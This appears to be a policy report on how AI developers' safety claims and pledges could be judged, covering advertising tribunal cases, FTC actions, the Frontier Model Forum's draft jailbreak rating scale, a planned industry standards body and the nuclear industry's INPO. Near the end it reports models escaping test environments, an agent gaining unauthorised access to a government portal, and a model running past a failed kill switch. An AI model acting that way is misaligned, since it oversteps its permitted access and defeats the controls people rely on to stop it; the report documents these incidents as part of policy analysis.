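Both tribunals expect a company to have evidence for an objective claim, one that can be checked, before publishing it. Puffery, which is vague or obviously exaggerated praise, needs no evidence. *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, the ASA's guidance on AI assistants, gives the example of a car insurance ad whose promise that the cover "really solves your problems" counted as puffery.

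The surrounding words can turn puffery into a claim that needs evidence. According to Mondaq's *The Ad Standard* (2026), NAD decided in one 2026 case that "World's Highest Quality" needed evidence because it stood beside descriptions of specific product features. A developer could therefore probably call its model "thoughtful" without evidence, but would probably need evidence to call it "the safest model" above a chart of test scores.

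NAD decides how much evidence a claim needs by using a test the FTC set out in 1972. It considers the type of product and claim, how much consumers gain if the claim is true, how easily the company could get evidence, what happens if the claim is false, and how much evidence experts would consider reasonable. These factors conflict for a claim about a frontier model's safety. A false claim could do great harm, which is a reason to require strong evidence, but experts haven't agreed on what would count as strong.

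| Type of statement | Example | Evidence the company would need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark result | A score on a named test | The test records, under conditions close to ordinary use |
| Availability | Apple's "Available Now" | A feature that customers can already use |
| Productivity gain | Microsoft's "Completing everyday tasks 29% faster" | Measurements of the work, not users' opinions of it |
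| Ranking | "The safest model" | Current tests against competitors |
| Promise about conduct | "We will not release a model unless outside experts have tested it" | Unsettled; perhaps a genuine plan to do so |

### NAD's decisions on AI products

NAD's first case against a frontier developer ended without a ruling on the merits. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond to speech and live video in real time. Mondaq's *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have To Be True* explains that Google had used still images and text prompts and had shortened the answers. After NAD asked about the video, Google unlisted it but left it in a blog post that explained how the demonstration was made, and NAD accepted this (BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024)).

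Apple promoted Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, as "Available Now" with the iPhone 16, which went on sale in September 2024. The image tools and the link to ChatGPT didn't arrive until that December, and priority notifications came in March 2025. Apple pointed to a footnote that led to a small notice at the bottom of the page that some features would come later. In BBB National Programs' *Apple Intelligence* (2025), the National Advertising Division (NAD) decided that the notice was too hard to find and contradicted the headline. The features worked by the time of the decision, but NAD still ruled against Apple because it had lacked support for the claims when it first made them.

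NAD asked Apple only to avoid suggesting that features were available before they were. Apple disagreed but complied. Customers also sued, and in May 2026 asked a federal judge to approve a $250 million settlement.

Microsoft claimed that 67% of users of its Copilot assistant "say they are more productive" after about six weeks, 70% after ten and 75% after more than ten. It based the claim on a survey of 885 users. NAD objected that people's impressions of their own productivity could not support such precise figures, even with the word "say" in the claim. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

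Copilot could not summarise documents longer than about 80,000 words, and Microsoft's advertising did not mention this. According to BBB National Programs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), NAD asked for no disclosure because Microsoft volunteered internal data on customer complaints and failed requests, which showed that very few users reached the limits.

Microsoft had already withdrawn its boldest claims, including the 29% figure and a projected return on investment of up to 457%. Kami Vision, which advertised a fall detector with "99% accuracy", also withdrew its claims. NAD treats a withdrawn claim as if NAD had recommended dropping it, but publishes no view on whether the claim was true. This works well for advertising because the ad disappears, but it would work badly for a broken safety pledge because the public would want to know what had happened.

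### The nearest cases to a safety claim

Neither NAD nor the ASA appears to have ruled on a claim that a general-purpose AI model is safe, or on whether a developer kept a safety pledge. Legal 500's *NAD’s AI-washing Cases Remind Advertisers To Qualify Performance Claims* (2026), a law-firm review from November, mentions no ruling of either kind. Most of the NAD decisions it covers concern healthcare, and several of those involve products meant to keep elderly people or children safe.

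In August 2026 NAD ruled on SafelyYou, whose cameras detect falls in homes for elderly people. The company submitted data on more than 143,000 falls over five years. According to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, NAD still rejected the claim that the system was "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs", because the company had acknowledged in its own report that the data could not show cause and effect. NAD accepted a narrower claim of 40% fewer falls "in the senior living communities we serve", though that claim also used the word "proven". BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026) reports that the evidence also supported a claim of over 99% accuracy in detecting falls, but that NAD wanted the ad to disclose that the figure came from a single study.

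Horizon Brands, a baby-monitor company, advertised that a feature would help in "ensuring" children's safety. NAD thought parents might take this to mean that the technology itself guaranteed safety. The company had tested the feature on small samples without documenting its method, and NAD recommended that it stop making safety assurances altogether. The same objection might apply to an AI company's safety assurance if it were based on a system card's brief account of the company's tests.

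### What the ASA has ruled on

The ASA's published cases on AI companies are mostly about offence. Mondaq's *Marketing Using AI* reports that in September 2026 the ASA upheld complaints against ads for several AI video generators that showed women transformed into explicit deepfakes. An earlier ruling concerned an app that invited users to make a video of themselves kissing a celebrity. The ASA has also dealt with accuracy and harm, acting against an AI product that made unauthorised medical claims and discouraged people from seeking essential treatment.

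The ASA's guidance states that the advertising code covers ads, not the products in them, and that the ASA cannot comment on what an AI product does or fails to do. The ASA could ask a developer for evidence that a model was as safe as its ad claimed, but it could not rule that the model was too dangerous to sell.

The ASA's chief executive, Guy Parker, said in November that the ASA would use its scanning software in 2027 to look for problems in ads for AI products and other sectors. He also wants OpenAI to join the ASA system because it is an increasingly important advertiser, and the body that collects the advertising levy will discuss funding with the company (Lewis Silkin's *From AI Sweeps To Green Claims* (2026)). If OpenAI contributed directly, as Google and Meta do, its funding would not be anonymous, as levy payments are.

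### Whether a safety framework is advertising

NAD's rules define advertising broadly, covering any paid commercial message meant to bring about a sale or to persuade people "of the value or usefulness of a company, product or service". In the Copilot case, NAD reviewed technical support pages because they were part of a website that sold Copilot licences. The productivity figures came from an article about AI adoption on the same site.

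On that reading, a blog post that announces a model and links to a subscription page is almost certainly advertising. A system card is harder to classify because it may help to sell the model, but it also reports the model's faults, and developers publish it partly for researchers and governments. If the developer copied a sentence from the card onto its sales page, NAD could review that sentence even if the card itself did not count as advertising.

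A safety framework is less like a sales pitch, although a company that publishes one presumably hopes it will persuade people of the company's value. A challenger could argue that this hope makes the framework advertising under NAD's definition. The developer could reply that it wrote the framework to keep a promise to governments, and that nobody reads one to choose a chatbot. In Britain, the ASA has covered companies' advertising claims on their own websites and social media since 2011, but it is similarly unclear whether a safety framework counts as advertising there.

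A developer that sells mainly to businesses could still face advertising review. Microsoft argued that its customers were professionals who could question its sales staff during a sales process that typically lasts nine months. NAD replied that a sales process cannot correct a misleading public claim that attracted the customer.

### Promises about future conduct

Apple's case also shows how NAD handles a promise. When NAD ruled, some of the advertised improvements to Apple's voice assistant, Siri, had not arrived, and Apple admitted that they would miss its planned date. NAD reviewed a revised page, on which Apple had put a bold notice under each feature saying it was still in development, and found that acceptable without asking whether Apple had broken its promise.

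NAD can review at least some pledges about the future. It has reviewed a long-range corporate target at least once, in a 2023 case about the meat company JBS's aim of reaching net zero by 2040. But under the rule in the Apple case, a company must have support for a claim at the time it makes the claim. A developer that sincerely promised outside testing in 2024 and dropped the plan in 2026 would seem to have had that support. NAD could ask the developer to remove the promise from its website, but the public would then be less informed and the model would still be untested.

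A statement about the past is much easier to judge. If the developer says on the sales page that outside experts tested the model before release, it must be able to show that they did. Advertising review could therefore catch a company that lied about a test, but not one that skipped the test and said nothing about it, because NAD would have no claim to review.

A February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI would have raised the same difficulty. Anthropic ran satirical Super Bowl ads, with headlines such as "Betrayal", that mocked OpenAI's plan to sell advertising inside ChatGPT and ended "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude" (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman called them "clearly dishonest" and replied that OpenAI's principles ruled out the kind of ads they depicted (TechRadar). Each company was in effect making a promise about its own future conduct. OpenAI could have taken the matter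 to NAD, but NAD does not seem to have published a decision on it.

### The FTC's role

The FTC can act against deceptive statements wherever a company makes them, so whether a system card counts as an ad matters less to the agency. It has long brought cases against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, and these cases are the closest American precedent for enforcing a voluntary safety pledge. Courts have often dismissed lawsuits over general corporate commitments as too vague to mislead anyone, but have let some lawsuits over specific statements of fact proceed.

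Several of the FTC's AI cases concerned claims about accuracy. The agency alleged that Workado, which sells software to detect AI-written text, had tested the software's accuracy only on academic writing but advertised it for wider use. It accused IntelliVision of claiming, without adequate evidence, that its facial recognition software was among the most accurate on the market. The case closest to safety involved Evolv, which allegedly had no support for claims that its security screening compared well with metal detectors. The FTC could treat a false statement about a model's safety tests similarly.

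If the FTC's current investigation of leading AI companies covers their statements about safety, it could establish facts that neither advertising tribunal could, because the FTC can demand documents.

The FTC's priorities change, though, so developers can't easily predict which statements it will pursue. In December 2025 it set aside a consent order against the AI writing company Rytr that it had finalised the year before (Simpson Thacher, *The Ad Standard*, 2026). In 2026 it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Writing for a digital-rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

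### How a rival could challenge a "safest model" claim

Suppose a developer puts "the world's safest AI model" on its subscription page, above a chart showing how often its model and three others refuse dangerous requests. A rival files a challenge with NAD. The subscription page is plainly advertising, and the chart makes it hard to call the slogan puffery. NAD might still decline the case as too technical. If it accepted, it would first decide what a reasonable customer would take "safest" to mean. Customers might take it to mean that the model refuses more dangerous requests, is harder to hack, or is less likely to delete files without permission. The developer would have to support every reasonable reading, but its chart covers only refusals.

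The evidence would have to compare the model with its competitors. NAD told both SafelyYou and the hearing-aid maker Starkey that they could not claim to lead their industries without such evidence. Starkey's case, brought by its competitor Sonova, is probably the best guide to what NAD would ask for. Starkey had put several brands of hearing aid on a dummy head in noisy conditions and used Whisper, an AI speech-to-text program, to count how many words came through. According to Kelley Drye's *NAD Addresses Whether Advertisers Can Use AI To Substantiate Claims* (2026), NAD accepted that AI testing had potential but found no evidence that Whisper's results matched what human wearers hear.

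Many safety tests also use one AI model to grade another's answers. The developer would need to show that the grader agreed with human experts and that the tested model's refusals of test questions predict how it behaves with real users.

The comparison would also have to be current. Four of the five rival brands that Starkey tested had updated their flagship products by the time of the challenge. AI companies replace their models at least as fast, so a chart that was accurate when published could be out of date before a 14-week review ended.

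NAD would very likely recommend that the developer drop the slogan. It might let the developer say that its model refused more dangerous requests than three named competitors on a particular test in a particular month. If the developer rejected the recommendation, NAD could refer the case to the FTC.

NAD would not rule on whether the model was safe enough to release. It also would not rule on whether the developer had followed its safety framework or allowed the outside testing it had promised, unless the page mentioned them. NAD would have no reason to examine the rival's own model, even if that model were more dangerous. The developer could comply by deleting the slogan and keep selling the same model, and NAD's rules would bar the rival from advertising its win.

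## Why no AI industry body rules on its members' pledges

Advertising review could catch a false claim about a safety test, but not a developer's quiet failure to run a test it had promised. Judging such failures would naturally fall to a body run by the developers themselves. They have had an association since 2023, and three of them plan to start a second organisation, but neither seems ready to hear complaints.

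### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In April 2026, Thomas wrote that xAI was the only major frontier lab outside it. *Our mission* describes the Forum as a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations. Members' fees fund the Forum, and a board of members' representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum does not lobby, so it avoids one of the conflicts that critics see in the British drug industry's association.

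The Frontier Model Forum's founding aims included identifying best practices for frontier models and supporting uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, according to a copy of the announcement kept by Longterm Wiki. The Forum has since published technical reports on safety frameworks and capability assessments, funded safety research, commented on government drafts and testified to a House subcommittee. In March 2025 it announced an information-sharing agreement, which its members use to tell one another about threats and vulnerabilities.

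That agreement gives members a reason not to want the Forum as their judge. A company that finds a hole in its own safeguards might keep quiet if the people it told could later rule against it. The Forum could have separate staff receive reports and judge members, but because it has so few members, a company might not trust the separation.

The Frontier Model Forum does assess companies when they apply. According to its *Membership*, applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and have a proven commitment to safety, which includes publicly acknowledging that such models pose risks. These criteria govern admission, and a company that meets them all could still break a safety pledge the following year.

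In November 2026 the Forum published something closer to a rulebook, a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it bypasses its safeguards, and the draft covers those that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that assessors give each jailbreak four scores from zero to three:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools
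- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily somebody without expertise could use it
- how easy it is to discover

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The first score matters most, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new can't rate highly even if it is easy to use. Anthropic had drafted a similar scale with its partners in July. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on its version before then.

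An adjudicator could use such a scale to decide whether a pledge applied, for example if a developer had promised to fix every critical jailbreak within a week. But the draft attaches no duty to any rating, so a company could leave a critical jailbreak open for a year without breaking a Forum rule. The baseline also shifts as models improve. A jailbreak that rated critical when the company learned of it might rate much lower by the time of a hearing, so a tribunal would need a rule on which date counts.

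The table sets the Forum, and the body that three of its members are planning, against the six parts of a tribunal.

| Part | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Admission criteria, technical reports and a draft rating scale, but no rules of conduct | Standards for testing, reporting incidents and carrying out existing pledges |
| Complainant | No complaints procedure | Not stated |
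| Fact-finder | None; members share information by agreement | Certified outside auditors, and possibly its own testers |
| Adjudicator | None | Not stated |
| Sanction | None published | Not set out |
| Legal backstop | None | None; the plan has no government oversight |

### The planned Standards Authority

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in his 12 September essay. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed the work and traced the idea to Demis Hassabis's proposal for a FINRA-style body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

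The companies had wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an executive order to create it. The order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it publicly, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

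*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 24 September 2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead with the group without the government. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Later accounts draw on this one report, which relies on unnamed sources. By 4 December, none of the three companies appeared to have announced a launch.

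The Authority would reportedly set out how the labs should carry out safety promises they have already made, which ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes as practical benchmarks. If it did this well, the benchmark for "outside experts will test the model" might specify a number of days and a level of access, so that somebody could judge whether a company had fallen short. The Authority would also support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself, partly because the Commerce Department's testing centre already does.

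It is unclear from these accounts who would rule on a disputed case, and the names under discussion don't settle it. According to 李, the candidates to lead the Authority included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

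Barnes and Christiano would be good people to ask how to test a model, but awkward choices for a panel judging OpenAI. Barnes's organization, METR, evaluates OpenAI's models, and Christiano helps oversee OpenAI's parent foundation. The planners may not have considered these ties because they aren't planning a panel.

### Codes that companies write for themselves

Drug companies and newspapers in Britain answer to a single code for each industry, but every frontier AI developer has its own safety framework. The number of companies with one more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). Two of them could release equally dangerous models, and only the one with the stricter framework would have broken a promise. That company could fairly complain that a tribunal that ruled against it was punishing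 it for promising more.

Most attempts at a common text have been too general to judge companies against. On 4 December King Charles launched ten principles that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had helped to develop. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported that they include the view that prudence at the frontier is common sense. It is hard to imagine a company being found in breach of that. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles aren't designed to shape a regulatory system.

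Texts that are easier to rule on may be coming. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an effort to turn international standards into specific criteria that third parties can check. The White House Accord's six signatories are also due to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, but a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) leaves open whether they will all adopt the same ones.

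Differences among AI companies' safety frameworks can't fully explain why no industry body rules on their pledges, because a tribunal doesn't strictly need a common code. The National Advertising Division applies one short rule, that advertisers must have support for their claims, whatever those claims are. An AI tribunal could apply an equally short rule, that developers must keep their published promises, but the companies have not agreed even to that.

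The companies' freedom to rewrite their frameworks probably matters more. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Thomas thinks competition left Anthropic no choice, and says OpenAI had responded to the same pressure by spending less time testing models before release.

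A tribunal could generally handle revised pledges by holding a developer to the version in force when training began, much as the PMCPA wants drug companies to remain liable for complaints that arrive before they leave its scheme. But this rule would have constrained Anthropic most on the pledge it most wanted to drop. Any company that expects to need the same freedom to drop a pledge has a reason not to join.

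These companies seem willing to accept some limits. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies separately called for tighter rules and pointed to their own recent decisions to pause testing and releases. They paused without a tribunal to make them, and they are asking for rules that would bind everyone. But they seem to resist being bound while a competitor isn't, and a voluntary tribunal would put whoever joined first in that position.

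### Legal risk and the developers outside

The companies might find antitrust law the easiest explanation to give, and it has some merit. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman is hostile to an antitrust exemption, and subscribers have already sued four developers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

A panel that only published its findings would run little antitrust risk, so legal caution doesn't explain why nobody has proposed one, though it may explain why the Authority's enforcement powers remain undefined. By September, no developer had accepted the Justice Department's offer of a meeting. The three labs have also gone ahead without the federal oversight that can protect FINRA from antitrust claims.

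Another difficulty is that some developers would be missing. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination, and ETV Bharat reports that Meta thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. 李 reports that the Authority's first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, although they could be included later if their models become capable enough. A developer that delayed a release to comply with a ruling might lose customers to one of these companies.

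Incomplete membership would make a tribunal less useful, but it hasn't stopped other industries from founding one. The largest British newspaper groups set up IPSO without the *Guardian* or the *Financial Times*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are going ahead without Meta, so they evidently think a partial body is worth having. But outsiders distrust such a small group. The Authority would write the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models, so it would have some control over which rivals it judged. Gomez's objection was as much about this as about antitrust. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who gets to write them.

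### The missing complainants

Nobody has been pressing for a place to bring complaints about AI safety pledges. In American advertising, companies bring complaints against rivals to win back customers. An AI developer that proved a competitor had skipped a safety test would be less sure of winning customers, since they may not choose a model on that basis.

A lab that complained about a rival would also invite scrutiny of itself. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had escaped their test environments. Elon Musk has proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release. This would give rivals grounds for complaints, but it would also require labs to hand unreleased products to the companies with the most to gain from a delay.

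Employees have gone to the public instead. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, made a similar warning days later. The Straits Times quotes both. Neither warning was about a particular broken pledge, so a tribunal could not have done much with them. Phone hacking had identifiable victims who could sue, and Hacked Off became a permanent campaign for their cause, but a safety test that was never run leaves no such victims.

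Complainants are lacking partly because there is no tribunal, and people rarely organise around a procedure that doesn't exist. Without them, though, the companies have faced little pressure to set up a tribunal, even as general pressure on them to act on safety has grown enormously.

### Scandal and the threat of law

Other industries mostly accepted judges when they were in trouble, as British newspapers did after public anger at the tabloids and sport did after the doping scandal at the 1998 Tour de France. American nuclear operators created their own regulator after the accident at Three Mile Island. Thomas notes that neither government regulation nor insurance had prevented that accident.

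The chemical industry is a warning that a scandal can produce promises and nothing more, because its code after Bhopal had no outside checks. The nuclear operators also had a federal regulator that could shut down a plant.

The scandals of 2026 seem large enough by comparison. Besides the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to Australia's portal for reporting Medicare statistics. The public learned of it only in September, from the prime minister. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had behaved unacceptably. The Accord, the Authority's plans and the King's principles all came within about three months of these disclosures, so the companies clearly felt they had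 to respond.

The threat of law has been much less steady. It looked real in early June, when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, Sam Altman met congressional leaders and two House members released a bipartisan draft bill (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules the day after the order. By September, Trump was calling warnings about AI risks "hoaxes" and the order to create a regulator had stalled.

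The three labs kept planning for a judge after that threat receded, when companies following the pattern of the British press would have lost interest. Some of the largest AI developers want legislation because it would bind their rivals too. Industries usually police themselves to keep the government out, but companies that are inviting the government in don't have that motive. Meta and Nvidia, which have more reason to fear regulation, found that they could help to stop it by objecting. This led to a kind of standoff in the autumn, in which the labs wanted the government to supervise a body and the government wanted the labs to agree on standards first.

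Pressure is growing abroad. On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan, and The National reports that Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, but they will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto. California could act sooner than Congress.

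The scandals also provoked different complaints. In the hacking affair, part of the outrage fell on the tribunal, which had cleared the newspaper. In 2026 people were alarmed that companies could not control their agents. They asked for slower development, outside testing and reliable off switches, but few asked who would decide whether a company had kept its word. The Authority's reported functions match these demands fairly closely, with inspectors and incident reports but no hearings.

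The planned body's enforcement powers are still undecided, and it would launch just as the new Congress begins work. British newspapers accepted compulsory arbitration only after Parliament came close to reopening the Leveson Inquiry. A bill that looked likely to pass, or that Trump had agreed to sign, might similarly lead companies to accept a panel that could rule against Google.

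## Whether a tribunal suits a few companies with rare technical disputes

A tribunal might not suit frontier AI developers, even if the threat of a law pushed them into accepting one. Advertisers, drug companies and brokers number in the hundreds or thousands and have the same kinds of dispute again and again, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. Few of their breaches would be visible from outside, the facts would often be technical and secret, and a ruling might come after the harm.

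Late rulings are the hardest of these problems to design around. The National Advertising Division (NAD) can take 14 weeks over a case because a misleading ad does limited damage in that time and stops doing damage when the advertiser withdraws it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but that doesn't undo a cyberattack already carried out with it, and nobody can recall a model whose weights people have downloaded.

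A slow ruling may also come after the company has moved on to another model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, that November. If somebody had complained about 2.5 Pro on its release day and the case had taken 52 weeks, the recent average for British drug cases, the ruling would have come four months after Google replaced the model.

### Who would be left to judge

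Suppose a former employee accuses Anthropic of breaking a safety pledge, and the other five signatories of the White House Accord have to supply the panel. Each has a tie to Anthropic:

- Google owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it.
- Nvidia makes chips that Anthropic uses, and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company.
- OpenAI, Meta and xAI sell competing models.

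The appeal panels in American advertising exclude anyone whose employer sells a competing product. In a case against Anthropic, that rule would leave only Nvidia of the five companies, and any sensible rule about investors would remove Nvidia too. If the body excluded only investors and suppliers, three rivals would judge Anthropic, and each might win customers from a ruling against it. If it excluded only rivals, Nvidia would decide alone whether a company it had invested in had broken its pledge.

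Adding member companies wouldn't help much, because they could also have a stake in the disputes. Microsoft, for example, has large financial ties to OpenAI and has agreed to invest in Anthropic, and AMD sells chips to Anthropic's rivals. The British drug industry could have the same problem, but it has more than 150 companies to choose from and can usually find executives whose employers have nothing at stake.

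A small membership also makes it easier to trade leniency. Advertisers have some reason to be strict, because a lax standard may help a competitor next year. Six companies that each expect to be accused eventually might instead go easy on one another without discussing it.

### A handful of cases a year

The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) received 192 complaints against drug companies in 2025 and took 119 forward. At the same rate per company, a body for six developers would hear roughly five cases a year. Frontier developers might face more complaints because they attract more attention than most drug companies, but hardly anyone can see when a developer skips a test, which would reduce the number.

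An AI tribunal that heard five cases a year would take 200 years to decide a thousand. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) formally investigates that many in under three years, so advertisers can look up how it treated claims like theirs, and its staff can notice when a draft ruling is inconsistent with earlier ones. An AI tribunal's five cases might involve five different safety frameworks, so one ruling would offer little guidance for the next. A mistaken early decision could remain the only precedent on its subject for years.

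Expertise would suffer too. A panel member who sat once a year would find that the tests had changed since the last case. Full-time staff would keep up better, but good engineers are unlikely to stay in a job where they mostly wait for complaints.

The cost per case would look absurdly high, though this matters less. The PMCPA's income from levies and charges is about £18,000 per ruling. Ten engineers at $1 million a year each, the salary that Thomas suggests, would cost an AI tribunal $2 million per ruling in engineers' salaries alone. Companies of this size could easily afford that, but they would be paying mostly for staff with too little to do, which would give a member that had just lost a case an easy argument for cutting the budget.

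### How the nuclear industry polices itself

The best counterexample is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded nine months after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. It had only 26 members in 2015, according to its former chief executive James Ellis, but they included every American nuclear utility (Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*).

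INPO inspects nuclear sites on a regular schedule rather than waiting for complaints. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined it in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry, and reported that a team of about 20 people spent two weeks inspecting each site every two years. About a third were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest were utility employees who joined for a single inspection, never at their own company.

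INPO then graded the site from one, the best, to five. Only the utilities' chief executives and the site's managers saw the results. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives and told them every site's grade. Any executive whose site had received a four had to explain it on the spot. A five meant the plant had serious problems and had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

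The chief executives put up with this because they thought an accident at one plant would hurt all of them. The oil-spill commission wrote that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades. "The industry knows we sink or swim together", an industry official told Claims Journal (2010). Good grades also lower insurance premiums. The utilities insure their plants through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which can see the grades and charges the better sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and its insurance would soon be in doubt.

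INPO is also backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From late 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little to satisfy the inspectors, and INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel of industry executives convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The oil-spill commission thought this was when the industry learned that INPO had real power.

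The commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped make nuclear power safer, though regulation also tightened after Three Mile Island and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has sometimes criticised INPO's inspections for a lack of scepticism, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

INPO solves the caseload problem because its inspectors visit every site and so stay in practice even when nobody complains. But it gives up much of what makes a tribunal useful to outsiders, since it publishes no rulings on individual plants and the public can't bring it cases. That may be right for reactor safety, but AI developers made their pledges publicly, and a confidential grade would not tell the public whether they had kept them.

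### Which of these conditions AI has

AI developers believe to some extent that they share a fate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that one careless developer could ruin the public's trust in all of them, so each has an incentive to cut corners and let much of the damage fall on its competitors. Many executives said similar things in 2026. But nothing that year damaged the whole industry the way Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power, and a developer can still hope to win the customers a disgraced rival loses.

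Utilities had less to gain from one another's troubles than AI companies do. Ellis lists several reasons other industries have found INPO hard to copy: a single crisis transformed the nuclear industry, most utilities served their own regions, and they used nearly identical technology with no trade secrets to protect. None of these conditions applies to AI. Safety also paid for itself more directly at a power plant, because a reactor that stops unexpectedly earns nothing. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. An AI developer, by contrast, usually saves time by skipping a safety test.

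Peer review in AI has barely started. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's released models in 2025, and METR's staff now work inside Anthropic, but no body inspects every developer on a schedule or issues confidential ratings. Trout sees a possible beginning in the Frontier Model Forum, but thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

Insurance gives developers little reason to be careful about the worst risks. Trout finds that standard policies exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and that no company can buy much more than $20 billion of cover. Some insurers have begun to cover smaller AI accidents. Trout suggests making catastrophe insurance compulsory and encouraging developers to insure one another, so that they would have to pay in advance for one another's carelessness.

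The nuclear record gives this some support. From 1975 a federal law required reactor operators to share the cost of a major accident, but only after it happened, and they set up no effective body to police one another until after the accident at Three Mile Island. The plant already had liability insurance, so insurance alone does not make an operator careful.

The AI industry has part of the shared belief and the beginnings of peer review, but it has no ratings and little relevant insurance. The largest gap is the lack of a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a reactor. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has no comparable power over a model.

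Even INPO is struggling to recruit newcomers. In April, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Silicon Valley entrepreneurs started many of the new nuclear companies, and some are reluctant to join a voluntary body whose benefits they haven't seen. Oklo, one of the nine and backed by Sam Altman, hoped to join as early as this year.

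### Repairs to the design

A tribunal could deal with conflicts of interest by appointing outside experts for fixed terms. INPO does something similar when it accredits utilities' training programmes. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) describes a pool of 16 to 24 people from the industry, universities and other fields, including some whom the NRC nominates. Five of them decide each case, and three must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

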